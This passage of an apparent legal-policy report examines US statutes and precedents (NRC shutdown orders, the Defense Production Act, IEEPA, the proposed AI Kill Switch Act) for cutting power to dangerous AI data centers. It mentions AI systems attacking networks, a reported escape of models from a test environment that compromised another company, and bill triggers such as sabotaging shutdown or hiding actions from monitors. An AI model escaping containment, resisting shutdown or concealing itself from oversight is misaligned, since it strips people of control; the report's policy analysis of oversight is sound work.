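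The section 404 ban would cover most of that gas too. The Fuel Use Act exempts gas that a user produces from its own well only if the well's maximum efficient output is below 250 million Btu a day. That is enough for about 1.2 megawatts, so a 1-gigawatt plant would need more than 860 such wells to rely on the exemption. The Act also exempts gas that is "commercially unmarketable" because of its quality or quantity, as determined under the Energy Secretary's rules. A data center might qualify if it ran on gas that an oil company would otherwise burn off as waste.

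Other customers on the same gas line can be a bigger obstacle to a shutoff than any preparation by the data center. If a plant has its own lateral pipeline, the pipeline company can close one valve without cutting off anyone else. Closing a line that the plant shares with a town also cuts off homes and perhaps a hospital. Restoring their gas is slow because workers must visit each building, check for leaks and relight the appliances. When low pressure forced a utility to shut off gas around Newport, Rhode Island, in January 2019, more than 7,000 customers lost heat, some for about a week.

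## Orders to shut down nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down immediately, before any hearing, and the order can stay in force until the NRC lifts it. Few powers over gas plants both take effect as quickly and last as long. But the NRC's best-known shutdown orders all concerned reactor safety. Its clearest power to close a safe reactor for national defense applies only after Congress declares a war or national emergency.

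To stop a reactor quickly, officials have to reach the people who operate it, because a conventional reactor can run for 18 to 24 months on the uranium already inside it, so cutting off its fuel supply would take too long. Operators can end the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, and most existing designs need electricity to pump the water that cools it. At a plant isolated from the grid, officials would have to leave the reactor's safety generators running even if they wanted to cut all power to the computers next door.

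### Why every reactor needs a license

Section 101 of the *Atomic Energy Act*, the 1954 law that opened nuclear power to private companies, makes it illegal to possess or use a reactor in the United States without a federal license. The only important exceptions are for certain reactors under the control of the Energy Department or the military. The Act requires a license because nuclear material is dangerous, so the requirement applies even if the reactor is not connected to the grid and no one sells its electricity. A reactor mounted on a trailer would also need a license, since the Act has no counterpart to the mobile-source exemption that xAI claimed for its turbines in Southaven. An owner who willfully ran a reactor without a license could go to prison for up to ten years.

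A data center that only buys power from a reactor does not need an NRC license. The NRC issues orders mainly to license holders, so an order would usually bind the reactor's operator but not the data center's. Grid operators' rules for data centers beside nuclear plants do not change the reactors' licenses.

### How a shutdown order works

Under the NRC's rules, in eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the agency serves the owner with an order that alleges violations, "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts deemed to be sufficient ground", so it need not accuse the owner of breaking a rule. The owner normally has 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing.

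The NRC can make the order immediately effective if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that a violation was willful. It must give its reasons. Senior staff can sign such orders under delegated authority, so the commissioners do not have to vote.

An owner who wants to restart before the hearing can ask the presiding officer, usually a panel of the NRC's administrative judges, to set aside the order's immediate effect. The only ground for doing so is that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. Adequate evidence is a low standard, close to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The owner must first produce evidence against the order, and the NRC's staff must then persuade the presiding officer that the order has enough support. The NRC (2015) amended the rule to clarify what each side must show.

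The staff has five days to respond to the owner's motion, but the presiding officer has no fixed deadline for a decision and cannot suspend the order while considering the motion. A ruling for the owner has no effect until the commissioners act on it, so the plant stays shut until then. If the presiding officer upholds the order's immediate effect, the owner can go to a federal appeals court. The court could suspend the order, but judges are reluctant to second-guess the NRC about whether a reactor is safe.

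Private groups have much less power over nuclear reactors than over gas turbines. The Atomic Energy Act does not allow citizen suits. Anyone can petition the NRC under 10 CFR 2.206 to take action. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, one petitioner asked it to suspend the license of every pressurized-water reactor, the most common type in the country (NRC's *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (1979) reproduces the petition). But the NRC can refuse such petitions, and courts will rarely review its refusals.

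### Revoking the license

A shutdown order usually suspends an owner's right to operate, while revocation ends it. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC revoke a license if the owner made a material false statement or violated the Act, the NRC's rules or the license, or if newly discovered conditions would have justified refusing the license. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the NRC must usually first give the owner notice and a chance to comply, and the owner can demand a hearing.

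A reactor may keep running after the NRC revokes its license, because section 188 lets the NRC take possession of it and operate it for as long as the "public convenience and necessity" requires, paying the owner for its use. Section 187 makes every license subject to later amendments of the Act and to new NRC rules. Congress could therefore require reactors to shut down in specified circumstances, and existing license holders could not object that their licenses came first.

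Section 186 also lets the NRC take back a license holder's nuclear fuel, or enter and operate the reactor, before following the usual procedures in cases "of extreme importance to the national defense and security" or to public health and safety. The usual type of American reactor must be shut down before its fuel can be removed, so an order to hand over the fuel would in effect be an order to shut down. However, Congress placed this power in a subsection about revoked licenses, and an owner could argue that the NRC may use it only when it has grounds to revoke a license.

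### The pipe calculations of 1979

On March 13, 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours because of a mistake in a computer program. The engineering company Stone & Webster had used the program to calculate how much stress an earthquake would put on safety-related pipes. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) explains that the program added forces algebraically, so forces in opposite directions canceled out.

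Suppose an earthquake's sideways motion pushed a pipe with a force of 10 units in one direction and its vertical motion pushed it with a force of 8 in the opposite direction. The program would record a force of 2. But it ignored timing, and at some moment both motions might push the same way with a combined force of 18. A common method that allows for uncertain timing takes the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives about 12.8. Pipes and supports designed for a force of 2 might fail in such an earthquake.

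The NRC's staff learned of the method on March 8. They spent the following weekend in Stone & Webster's Boston offices checking new calculations for Beaver Valley, a plant in Pennsylvania, and found stresses above the permitted limits. An earthquake could have both caused an accident and disabled the systems meant to control it, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (1979). The NRC issued the orders five days after its staff learned of the problem. The orders covered Beaver Valley, Maine Yankee, FitzPatrick in New York and two reactors at Surry, Virginia, one of which was already shut for repairs.

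Devanney, a blogger critical of nuclear regulation, puts the five reactors' combined capacity at about 4 gigawatts. That is roughly as much as all the on-site generation running at American data centers in October 2026. Stone & Webster's witnesses told Congress that the NRC had safe alternatives, such as reducing the reactors' power or posting an earthquake watch. The chairman of the NRC (1979) replied that the plants had to be able to shut down safely in an earthquake, and the agency was not sure they could.

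Maine Yankee's owner did not ask for a hearing. It redid the calculations and made the necessary changes, and the NRC ended the order on May 24, after 72 days. The NRC lifted another of the orders on August 22, after more than five months.

The agency later found that 20 other operating reactors had used the same method of adding forces, but it did not close them all. By July it had resolved the problem at 13 and let several others run while their owners or its staff finished checking. An owner ordered to shut down immediately could point to such differences in treatment, though courts give agencies wide latitude in choosing whom to act against first.

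Opponents of Maine Yankee gave other reasons for keeping it closed, including its alleged lack of a proper evacuation plan. The NRC answered that once the owner had fixed the pipe problem, the plant could restart unless another safety concern was serious enough to justify a shutdown by itself. As with air permits, an official who shut down a reactor over a real fault in order to stop a dangerous AI system would lose the legal basis for the shutdown once the owner repaired the fault.

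### The sleeping operators of 1987

The NRC can order a reactor to shut down because of how its staff behave, even when the equipment works. It did so in 1987 at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. On March 24, the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. On March 31, it ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours and told the owner not to restart either unit without permission. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that at least one member of the control room staff had periodically slept or been inattentive on duty for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known.

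The NRC's executive director, Victor Stello, wrote that he lacked "reasonable assurance" that the owner would run the plant safely. He concluded that continued operation was "an immediate threat to the public health and safety", although the NRC had not identified any accident that was about to happen. Lochbaum (2018) quotes the order at length in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. Stello's reasoning helps the case for a broad shutdown power because it lets the NRC close a plant when it has lost confidence in the people in charge, but his doubts were about their ability to run a reactor.

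The closure lasted much longer than those of 1979. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart. Unit 2 was running by late April, and the NRC eased the remaining restrictions in steps, allowing 70 percent power from June 28. The NRC ended the order's requirements on October 5. Unit 3, which had also needed new pipes and fuel, restarted in December, more than two and a half years after the order.

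The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including replacement electricity and its share of a $1.25 million fine. The company could buy that electricity from the grid, but an islanded data center could not.

The NRC has broad discretion over when to issue and lift such an order. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes* reports that in 1983 the NRC gave five reactors 30 days to shut down for inspections of cracked pipes. In 2007, when security guards at Peach Bottom were caught sleeping, the NRC neither fined the owner nor closed the plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* found that at the time of the 1987 order, the NRC had no criteria for what it or the owner should do after a shutdown. An owner may therefore struggle to predict how long a closure will last.

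### Section 108: war or national emergency

Section 108 of the Act is the only part that lets the NRC suspend a license expressly for national defense. It applies "[w]henever the Congress declares that a state of war or national emergency exists". Under the U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, the NRC can then suspend any license, take back nuclear fuel, or order a licensed reactor to operate, and its staff may enter the plant to do either of the last two. In each case the NRC must judge the step necessary to "the common defense and security".

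The president alone cannot trigger section 108. Presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies, but those declarations activate other statutes. An undeclared war would not trigger section 108 either, although it might be enough for an order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before it passed the Atomic Energy Act.

Congress can act quickly when it agrees. In December 1941, it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. After a declaration, the NRC could suspend a license without finding anything wrong with the reactor. Section 108 sets no time limit and does not require a hearing first. It provides for compensation for damage caused by taking fuel or operating a plant, according to FindLaw, but does not mention losses from a suspended license. An owner could still claim that the government had taken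 its property and owed compensation under the Constitution.

The NRC could also use Section 108 to keep a data center running. If the military depended on an AI system during a declared war, the NRC could order the operation of the reactor that powered it, even if the owner objected.

### Whether dangerous computing could justify an order

The Act defines "common defense and security" as "the common defense and security of the United States", which does little to clarify what the phrase covers. If Congress had declared an emergency and an AI system was attacking military networks, the NRC could reasonably judge it necessary to suspend the license of the reactor powering the system. Section 108 leaves the decision to the NRC's judgment and does not require the danger to come from nuclear material. A system that mainly threatened jobs or spread false information would be much harder to fit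 under the phrase.

The best counterargument comes from *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), in which a federal appeals court interpreted the same phrase in the rules for granting licenses. The court concluded that Congress had been thinking mainly of keeping nuclear material and secrets out of the wrong hands. The NRC's practice fits that reading. For example, its *Issuance of Orders Imposing Additional Physical Protection Measures* (2002) concerns orders to protect shipments of used fuel. But *Siegel* did not involve a declared war, during which a wider reading would be more natural. A Congress willing to declare an emergency over an AI system could also avoid the question by passing a law to shut the system down.

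Section 186 may give the NRC a way to shut down a reactor in peacetime. The NRC cannot issue a commercial license to anyone if it believes that doing so would be "inimical to the common defense and security", and it can revoke a license because of new information that would have justified a refusal. The NRC might therefore argue that it would never have licensed a reactor for a company running a dangerous AI system. This argument is weak if a separate power company owns the reactor, because the test concerns the license holder. It is somewhat stronger if the AI company holds the license itself, though *Siegel* is still an obstacle.

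The words "public health, safety, or interest" in the shutdown procedure probably would not give the NRC authority that the Act does not, because they only determine when an order can take effect immediately. The Supreme Court's ruling on similar words in the Natural Gas Act, *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), supports this reading.

The NRC's position would be far stronger if the computing threatened the reactor. For example, an AI system might break into the plant's controls, or a fire among the data center's batteries might endanger safety equipment. The NRC requires nuclear plants to protect important computer systems against cyberattacks, and it could respond to either threat with an ordinary safety order. The reactor would stay shut down only until the owner had dealt with that threat, even if the AI system remained dangerous to everyone else.

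### Reactors authorized by the Energy Department or the military

If the Energy Department or the military authorizes a reactor, the NRC may have no license to suspend. Section 110 of the Act exempts from licensing a reactor that a company builds or operates "under contract with and for the account of" the Energy Department. It also exempts reactors that the president authorizes the military to acquire for military purposes, including those that contractors run.

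President Trump expanded the use of these exemptions in May 2025, when he signed four executive orders on nuclear power. The Energy Department's Reactor Pilot Program and the military's Janus Program soon followed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. In one of the orders, Executive Order 14299, Trump told the Energy Department to use its legal powers to approve privately funded reactors on its land for AI data centers and other national security needs, and to aim to have the first running within 30 months. He also told the Army to have an Army-regulated reactor running at a domestic base by September 30, 2028.

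Shutdown authority changes hands along with the approval:

| Who authorizes the reactor | Who can order it to stop | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | NRC commissioners or senior staff | Atomic Energy Act and the license |
| Energy Department | Energy Secretary | Department safety rules and the contract |
| Military | The responsible military department | Military reactor rules, command authority and the contract |

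The Energy Secretary may have the broadest peacetime power to shut down a reactor. Under the department's enforcement rules, 10 CFR part 820, the secretary can issue a compliance order that requires a work stoppage when a situation violates a safety requirement or is inconsistent with "the terms of a contract". The order normally takes effect immediately. The operator has 15 days to ask the secretary to withdraw or change it, but must obey in the meantime.

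The Department of Energy could negotiate a contractual right to stop a reactor for reasons unrelated to nuclear safety. A contract for a reactor beside an AI data center could require a shutdown if the department found that the computing endangered the public. On federal land, the data center's lease could contain a similar clause. The president could also tell the Energy Secretary to use these rights, since the department is not an independent agency. But officials might be reluctant to use them, because the department is also trying to promote these reactors. Congress split the old Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

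The same 1974 law limits the Energy Department's exemption. It requires an NRC license for most of the department's demonstration reactors if they are part of an electric utility's system or are operated to show that the design is suitable for commercial use. A reactor that powered a commercial data center would closely resemble such a demonstration. The department might argue that it was conducting research or meeting a national security need. If a court disagreed, the reactor would need an NRC license and be subject to the NRC's shutdown procedure.

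Executive Order 14299 created another possible shutdown power. It told the Energy Department to start designating AI data centers at or working with its sites as critical defense facilities where appropriate. If a separate company owned and operated a data center's reactor, the designation could bring the reactor under the grid-security power in section 215A of the Federal Power Act.

In late 2026, these programs were still mostly approving designs and choosing projects. In August, the Energy Department approved a safety design agreement for an underground reactor (Proctor (2026), *DOE Approves Safety Design of Deep Fission's Underground SMR*). The agreement is a step toward authorization but does not allow the reactor to run. The department's National Reactor Innovation Center selected 13 more projects the same month (Patel (2026), *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*). In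 October, the department's review of Antares Nuclear's Mark-1 reactor, which is meant to produce electricity, moved forward (Patel (2026), *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*). No large data center is publicly known to run on a reactor authorized this way.

The NRC still regulates the projects closest to supplying data centers at scale. *Three dormant US nuclear reactors are being restarted* (Hale, 2026) describes closed plants that owners are bringing back to meet AI demand. Two of them, Three Mile Island Unit 1 and Duane Arnold in Iowa, have agreements with Microsoft and Google. Both will supply the grid, so an NRC order against either reactor would not by itself turn off the companies' computers. X-energy, a reactor company that Amazon backs, received federal approval in 2026 to build four small reactors at a Dow chemical site in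 Texas. But *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that no small modular reactor yet operates commercially in the United States.

A company can move from Energy Department or military oversight to licensing by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In a final rule issued in autumn 2026, the NRC let applicants for commercial licenses rely on safety findings that the department or the military had already made about a tested design. The NRC could still order a reactor licensed this way to shut down.

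### Recent changes at the NRC

Another of the May 2025 orders, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. As of July 2026, the shutdown procedure was almost unchanged. Its only amendment that year added references to Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, and did not change the tests for whether an order takes effect immediately. On October 30 the NRC announced tighter schedules for contested hearings, most of which are due to finish in about a year. Those schedules cover license applications, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), so they probably will not shorten a dispute over a shutdown order.

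Larger changes may follow from a July 2026 proposal covering licensing, emergency preparedness and quality assurance, in which POWER Magazine counted 17 measures. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the proposal among those that would amend Part 2, which contains the shutdown procedure. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the final version as due in February 2027 and more than a dozen other rules as scheduled for that year. Looser safety rules would leave the NRC with fewer violations to cite, although it could still act on a hazard that broke no rule.

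The NRC still enforces its rules. Morgan Lewis reports that the agency took 71 of the more serious types of enforcement action in 2025, compared with 73 in 2024. These include fines and violation notices, and they apply to hospitals and other users of radioactive material as well as reactors.

The NRC has lost some of its independence from the White House, which could affect a shutdown order more than any of these rules. Executive Order 14215, signed in February 2025, requires independent agencies to submit significant regulations, but not individual shutdown orders, for White House review. It also forbids federal employees from adopting a legal position that contradicts the president or the attorney general. If the attorney general took a position on whether "common defense and security" covers dangerous computing, the NRC's staff would have to accept it.

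In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, who said the president had given no cause. By statute, a president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The dismissal may make commissioners reluctant to go against the president's wishes on whether to close a reactor.

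## War and emergency powers of the president, and proposed laws on AI

The president can influence how the NRC treats a reactor but has no general power to close a private power plant, even in an emergency. Congress has given presidents powers to deal with shortages, foreign threats and war, and a president might try to use one of them against a data center's turbines. These powers are poorly suited to a danger that comes from the computing. Several bills before Congress in 2026 would deal with the AI system directly, but none had become law by early December.

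### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers gave notice of a nationwide strike. President Harry Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons, so he ordered the Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The order cited no particular statute and relied on Truman's general powers as president and commander in chief, according to the summary preceding the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

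The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. The majority disagreed on how strict this rule was. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted on specific authority. Justice Tom Clark thought a president might act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had not set a procedure for it.

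Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought the president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicted with the will of Congress. A president who ordered turbines to stop without authority from a statute would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress has said when the government may close a plant in an emergency, for example in section 303 of the Clean Air Act and section 404 of the Fuel Use Act. The owner could argue that Congress meant to rule out closures that did not meet those conditions, just as it had rejected in 1947 a power to seize plants in labor disputes.

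The president might have more authority to act alone in a sudden attack. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court accepted that President Abraham Lincoln could blockade Southern ports before Congress had authorized a war. If an AI system were disabling military networks, the government would surely argue that the president could cut its power without waiting for Congress. That argument would weaken with each day that Congress had a chance to act and did not.

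The government lost the steel case 55 days after seizing the mills. A trial judge ruled against the seizure on April 30, but an appeals court suspended his ruling the same day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court's decision on June 2. Even an unlawful order can close a plant for weeks if the courts let it stand while they consider the case.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry to promote the national defense, which the Act defines to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. Its priority power can make a company fill a defense order before its other orders. Its allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary.

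The priority power could keep a data center from getting turbines that the manufacturer has not yet delivered. If the Pentagon needed generators for its bases, it could require the manufacturer to serve it first, and the data center would have to wait longer. The government could also use this power to direct gas or a scarce spare part to a defense customer. The Act protects a supplier from liability if complying causes it to delay or not fill other customers' orders.

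This would rarely stop a plant that was already running. A turbine can run for thousands of hours between major overhauls, and a priority order for gas takes only what the defense customer needs. The Act once allowed the president to requisition equipment, possibly including installed turbines, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

The allocation power is more promising. Presidents have delegated this power over energy to the Energy Secretary, and the department's rules (10 CFR part 217) allow allocation orders called directives. A directive can require a company to stop producing something or prohibit it from using particular materials or facilities. An order prohibiting a data center from burning natural gas would fit that description.

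The department would still need a shortage to use its allocation power. Its rules reserve allocation for cases where supplies cannot meet defense needs through priority orders alone, or where such orders would severely disrupt the economy. Congress also requires the president to make two findings before using the Act to control the general distribution of a material. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would cause appreciable hardship in the civilian market. In April 2020, when nobody disputed that masks and medical gloves were scarce, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep them from leaving the country.

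A president might argue that closing a dangerous data center protects critical infrastructure and so promotes national defense under the Defense Production Act, whether or not gas is scarce. But the Act gives the president power to "allocate" materials, which normally means sharing them out, and an order that takes gas from one customer without giving it to another is not really allocation. Courts have also become reluctant to find major new powers in old statutes. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order used the Act only to require AI developers to report on their largest models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

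An order under the Defense Production Act can take effect without a hearing, and a company must obey it even if it has requested an exception. A willful violation is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so the government would probably also seek an injunction. Congress grants the main powers only for limited periods. Its 2018 renewal ran until September 30, 2025, so a later order is valid only if an extension is in force.

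### The gold mines of 1942

The closest precedent for shutting down a private industry by federal order comes from the Second World War. Early in 1941, defense officials foresaw shortages of copper, other nonferrous metals, and the machinery to mine them. They gave important mines priority for new equipment and put gold mines last. By March 1942, the larger gold mines had only the machinery and supplies already on hand.

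The copper mines then ran short of skilled workers, because the army had drafted some and other industries paid better. Gold miners were the only large group with the right skills. On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board, which ran the wartime industrial economy, issued Limitation Order L-208. The order, which FindLaw reprints in full, required every "nonessential" gold mine to close in the shortest possible time. After seven days a mine could not break new ore, and after 60 days it could do only the minimum work needed to maintain its equipment and keep its tunnels safe.

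The order exempted small mines. An underground mine could continue if it had produced no more than 1,200 tons of ore in 1941 and kept its output below 100 tons a month. Other owners could appeal to the board by letter if closing would cause them exceptional and unreasonable hardship, and the board granted several exceptions. Willful violators faced fines or prison.

The board never took possession of a mine. At first it did not control what owners did with their idle machinery, but from November 1942 they needed its permission to sell any. The board relaxed that rule in August 1943 and revoked the whole order on June 30, 1945, after almost 33 months. The Supreme Court later described the number of gold miners who had moved to other metal mines as "disappointingly small".

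Order L-208 relied on a wartime statute that let the president allocate scarce materials and facilities. Congress reused much of the statute's wording in the Defense Production Act, so the dispute over the order's validity still matters. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (Cetient), Chief Judge Jones of the Court of Claims sided with the government. He conceded that the statute had not authorized the clause requiring mines to close, but he thought the clauses banning the use of critical materials were valid and would have closed the mines anyway.

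Officials who wanted to use the Defense Production Act against a data center could take the same approach. An order barring all data centers in a region from burning gas for the next 60 days, because military bases and hospitals need it, would be much easier to defend than an order to "cease operations." The latter would invite the objection that the Act does not mention closing anything.

### Whether the owner would be entitled to compensation

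The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The gold companies argued that Order L-208 had taken their right to mine. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956), the U.S. Court of Claims considered the order arbitrary and agreed that the government owed compensation to six of the companies. Three others lost because they had not shown that they could have kept operating without the order.

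In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an award to mine owners for losses caused by a wartime order. The Court gave weight to the fact that the government had not occupied or used the mines. The government had temporarily regulated the use of equipment and labor needed for the war, and the owners' losses were incidental to that regulation. The Court also rejected the claim that the order was arbitrary, although its preamble referred only to materials and a dominant purpose was to free workers. The government had estimated that losing the case might cost it $30 million to $60 million.

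Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought the order had the same practical effect as a temporary seizure, for which the government would have had to pay. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court had made the government compensate a company whose mine it had seized and run during the war. The distinction between those cases gives officials a reason to stay out of a data center. An order to stop the turbines looks like regulation, but the owner would have a much stronger claim to compensation if soldiers occupied the site or engineers removed the equipment.

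*Central Eureka* would probably apply if the government closed data centers during a major war to free their gas, turbines or electricians for use elsewhere. But L-208 covered a whole industry that officials considered nonessential, and the government would have trouble calling all computing nonessential because the Pentagon uses AI models for its own operations. An order against one company would also look less like an effort to conserve resources.

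A closure also hurts a data center more than a gold mine. Gold left in the ground is still there when the mine reopens, but large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. A closure as long as L-208's would use up roughly half that time. Outside wartime, a court would normally weigh the size of the owner's loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action, under *Penn Central Transportation v. New York City* (1978). The owner of an AI data center could claim an enormous loss.

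If officials closed the data center because it was dangerous, *Central Eureka* would hardly matter, because the government usually does not have to pay for preventing serious harm to others. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), for example, Virginia ordered landowners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, and the Supreme Court required no payment for the trees' lost value. The government would need good evidence of the danger, though. If the AI system turned out to be harmless, the owner's claim would be much stronger.

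A claim for compensation does not prevent a shutdown, because the owner normally has to sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims after the closure. The gold mining companies did not learn until 1958 that they would get nothing. A president might still hesitate to order a shutdown that could cost the government billions of dollars.

### Property with a foreign interest

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) authorizes a much broader range of actions than the Defense Production Act. After declaring a national emergency, the president may "prevent or prohibit" any use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president can issue an order within a day, without a hearing, and willfully violating it can bring up to 20 years in prison. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

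The foreign-interest requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds. Treasury Department rules under the Act commonly define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", so a foreign lender, landlord or part owner could be enough. The first investors in OpenAI's Stargate project, for example, included SoftBank of Japan and MGX of the United Arab Emirates. The Act would be harder to apply to a company that used only American money and equipment.

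The president must also identify an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. An AI system that a foreign government had hijacked would meet this test, but it is less clear that a system an American company trained in Texas and lost control of there would. Courts rarely question a president's claim that a threat exists, but they might be less willing to accept a claim that a domestic threat came from abroad.

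In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, holding 6–3 that the president's power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling suggests that the Court would be skeptical if a president used the Act to govern domestic AI. It is a weaker argument against an order to stop turbines in which a foreign party has a real interest, because the Act expressly mentions prohibiting the use of property but never mentions tariffs.

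An AI company might also rely on IEEPA's exception for informational materials, which bars the president from using the Act to regulate their import or export "directly or indirectly". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exception to block President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A company that sold AI-written text to foreign customers could argue that cutting its electricity indirectly banned its exports. The government would reply that it was acting against a dangerous machine, regardless of the text it produced.

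Action under a related law has already interrupted an AI service. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

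The controls on Anthropic's models were probably the closest the federal government has come to shutting down a leading AI model. They worked quickly, and nobody had to shut off a generator. But they only restricted who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to turn off any computers. A company whose own staff were running a dangerous experiment could have complied by keeping foreign nationals out of it.

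### Cutting communications instead of power

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communication facilities. To close a radio station, which could include a satellite link, the president must proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency. To close a "facility or station for wire communication", which would include fiber-optic lines, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. The power over wire facilities expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner.

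Neither provision mentions power plants. The government might argue that a data center is a facility for wire communication, since the Act's definition includes equipment "incidental to" sending signals. It might also argue that closing the facility means stopping its generators. This would stretch the definition a long way, because most of a data center's equipment computes rather than transmits, and a training run needs no outside connection.

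For some dangers, disconnecting the data center from outside networks would be better than cutting its power. An AI system that was attacking other computers over the internet could no longer reach them, and investigators could examine it while it ran. The president would have to close every fiber line and satellite link at about the same time, and a large campus may buy service from several carriers. A disconnected system could still be dangerous if its operators were using it to design a weapon and could carry the results out by hand.

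### The AI Kill Switch Act

If a law let officials order an AI system shut down, the source of the system's electricity would not matter, but no enacted federal statute gives them that power. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, so it cannot be the basis for a binding order. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

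The federal bill that comes closest to granting this authority is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The secretary would have to act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

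A covered incident can be:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

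The order would take effect without a hearing and would have no expiration date. The company could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day, about 160 times the daily penalty that the NAACP is seeking from xAI under the Clean Air Act. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction.

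The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that the shutdown could be reversed. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

The bill does not mention electricity. It lets the secretary order any action proportionate to the incident, so an order could perhaps require a company to turn off generators it owns. The bill would not cover a separate power supplier, such as Williams at Meta's data centers in Ohio. This exclusion would matter only if the AI company could not or would not stop the computers itself. Officials would then need other authority to cut the power.

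Some of the most worrying systems might also fall outside the bill. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, but only if the company offers the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out a new model that a company is using only internally. The secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could close the gap in one of those updates.

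The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites that incident as a reason for the bill and says the bill would address it. Tom's Hardware notes that an identical incident would apparently not trigger the new power, because it began as a test. The press release's other example, the hacking ability of Anthropic's models, would not obviously qualify either, because an ability that nobody has misused is not an incident.

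### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

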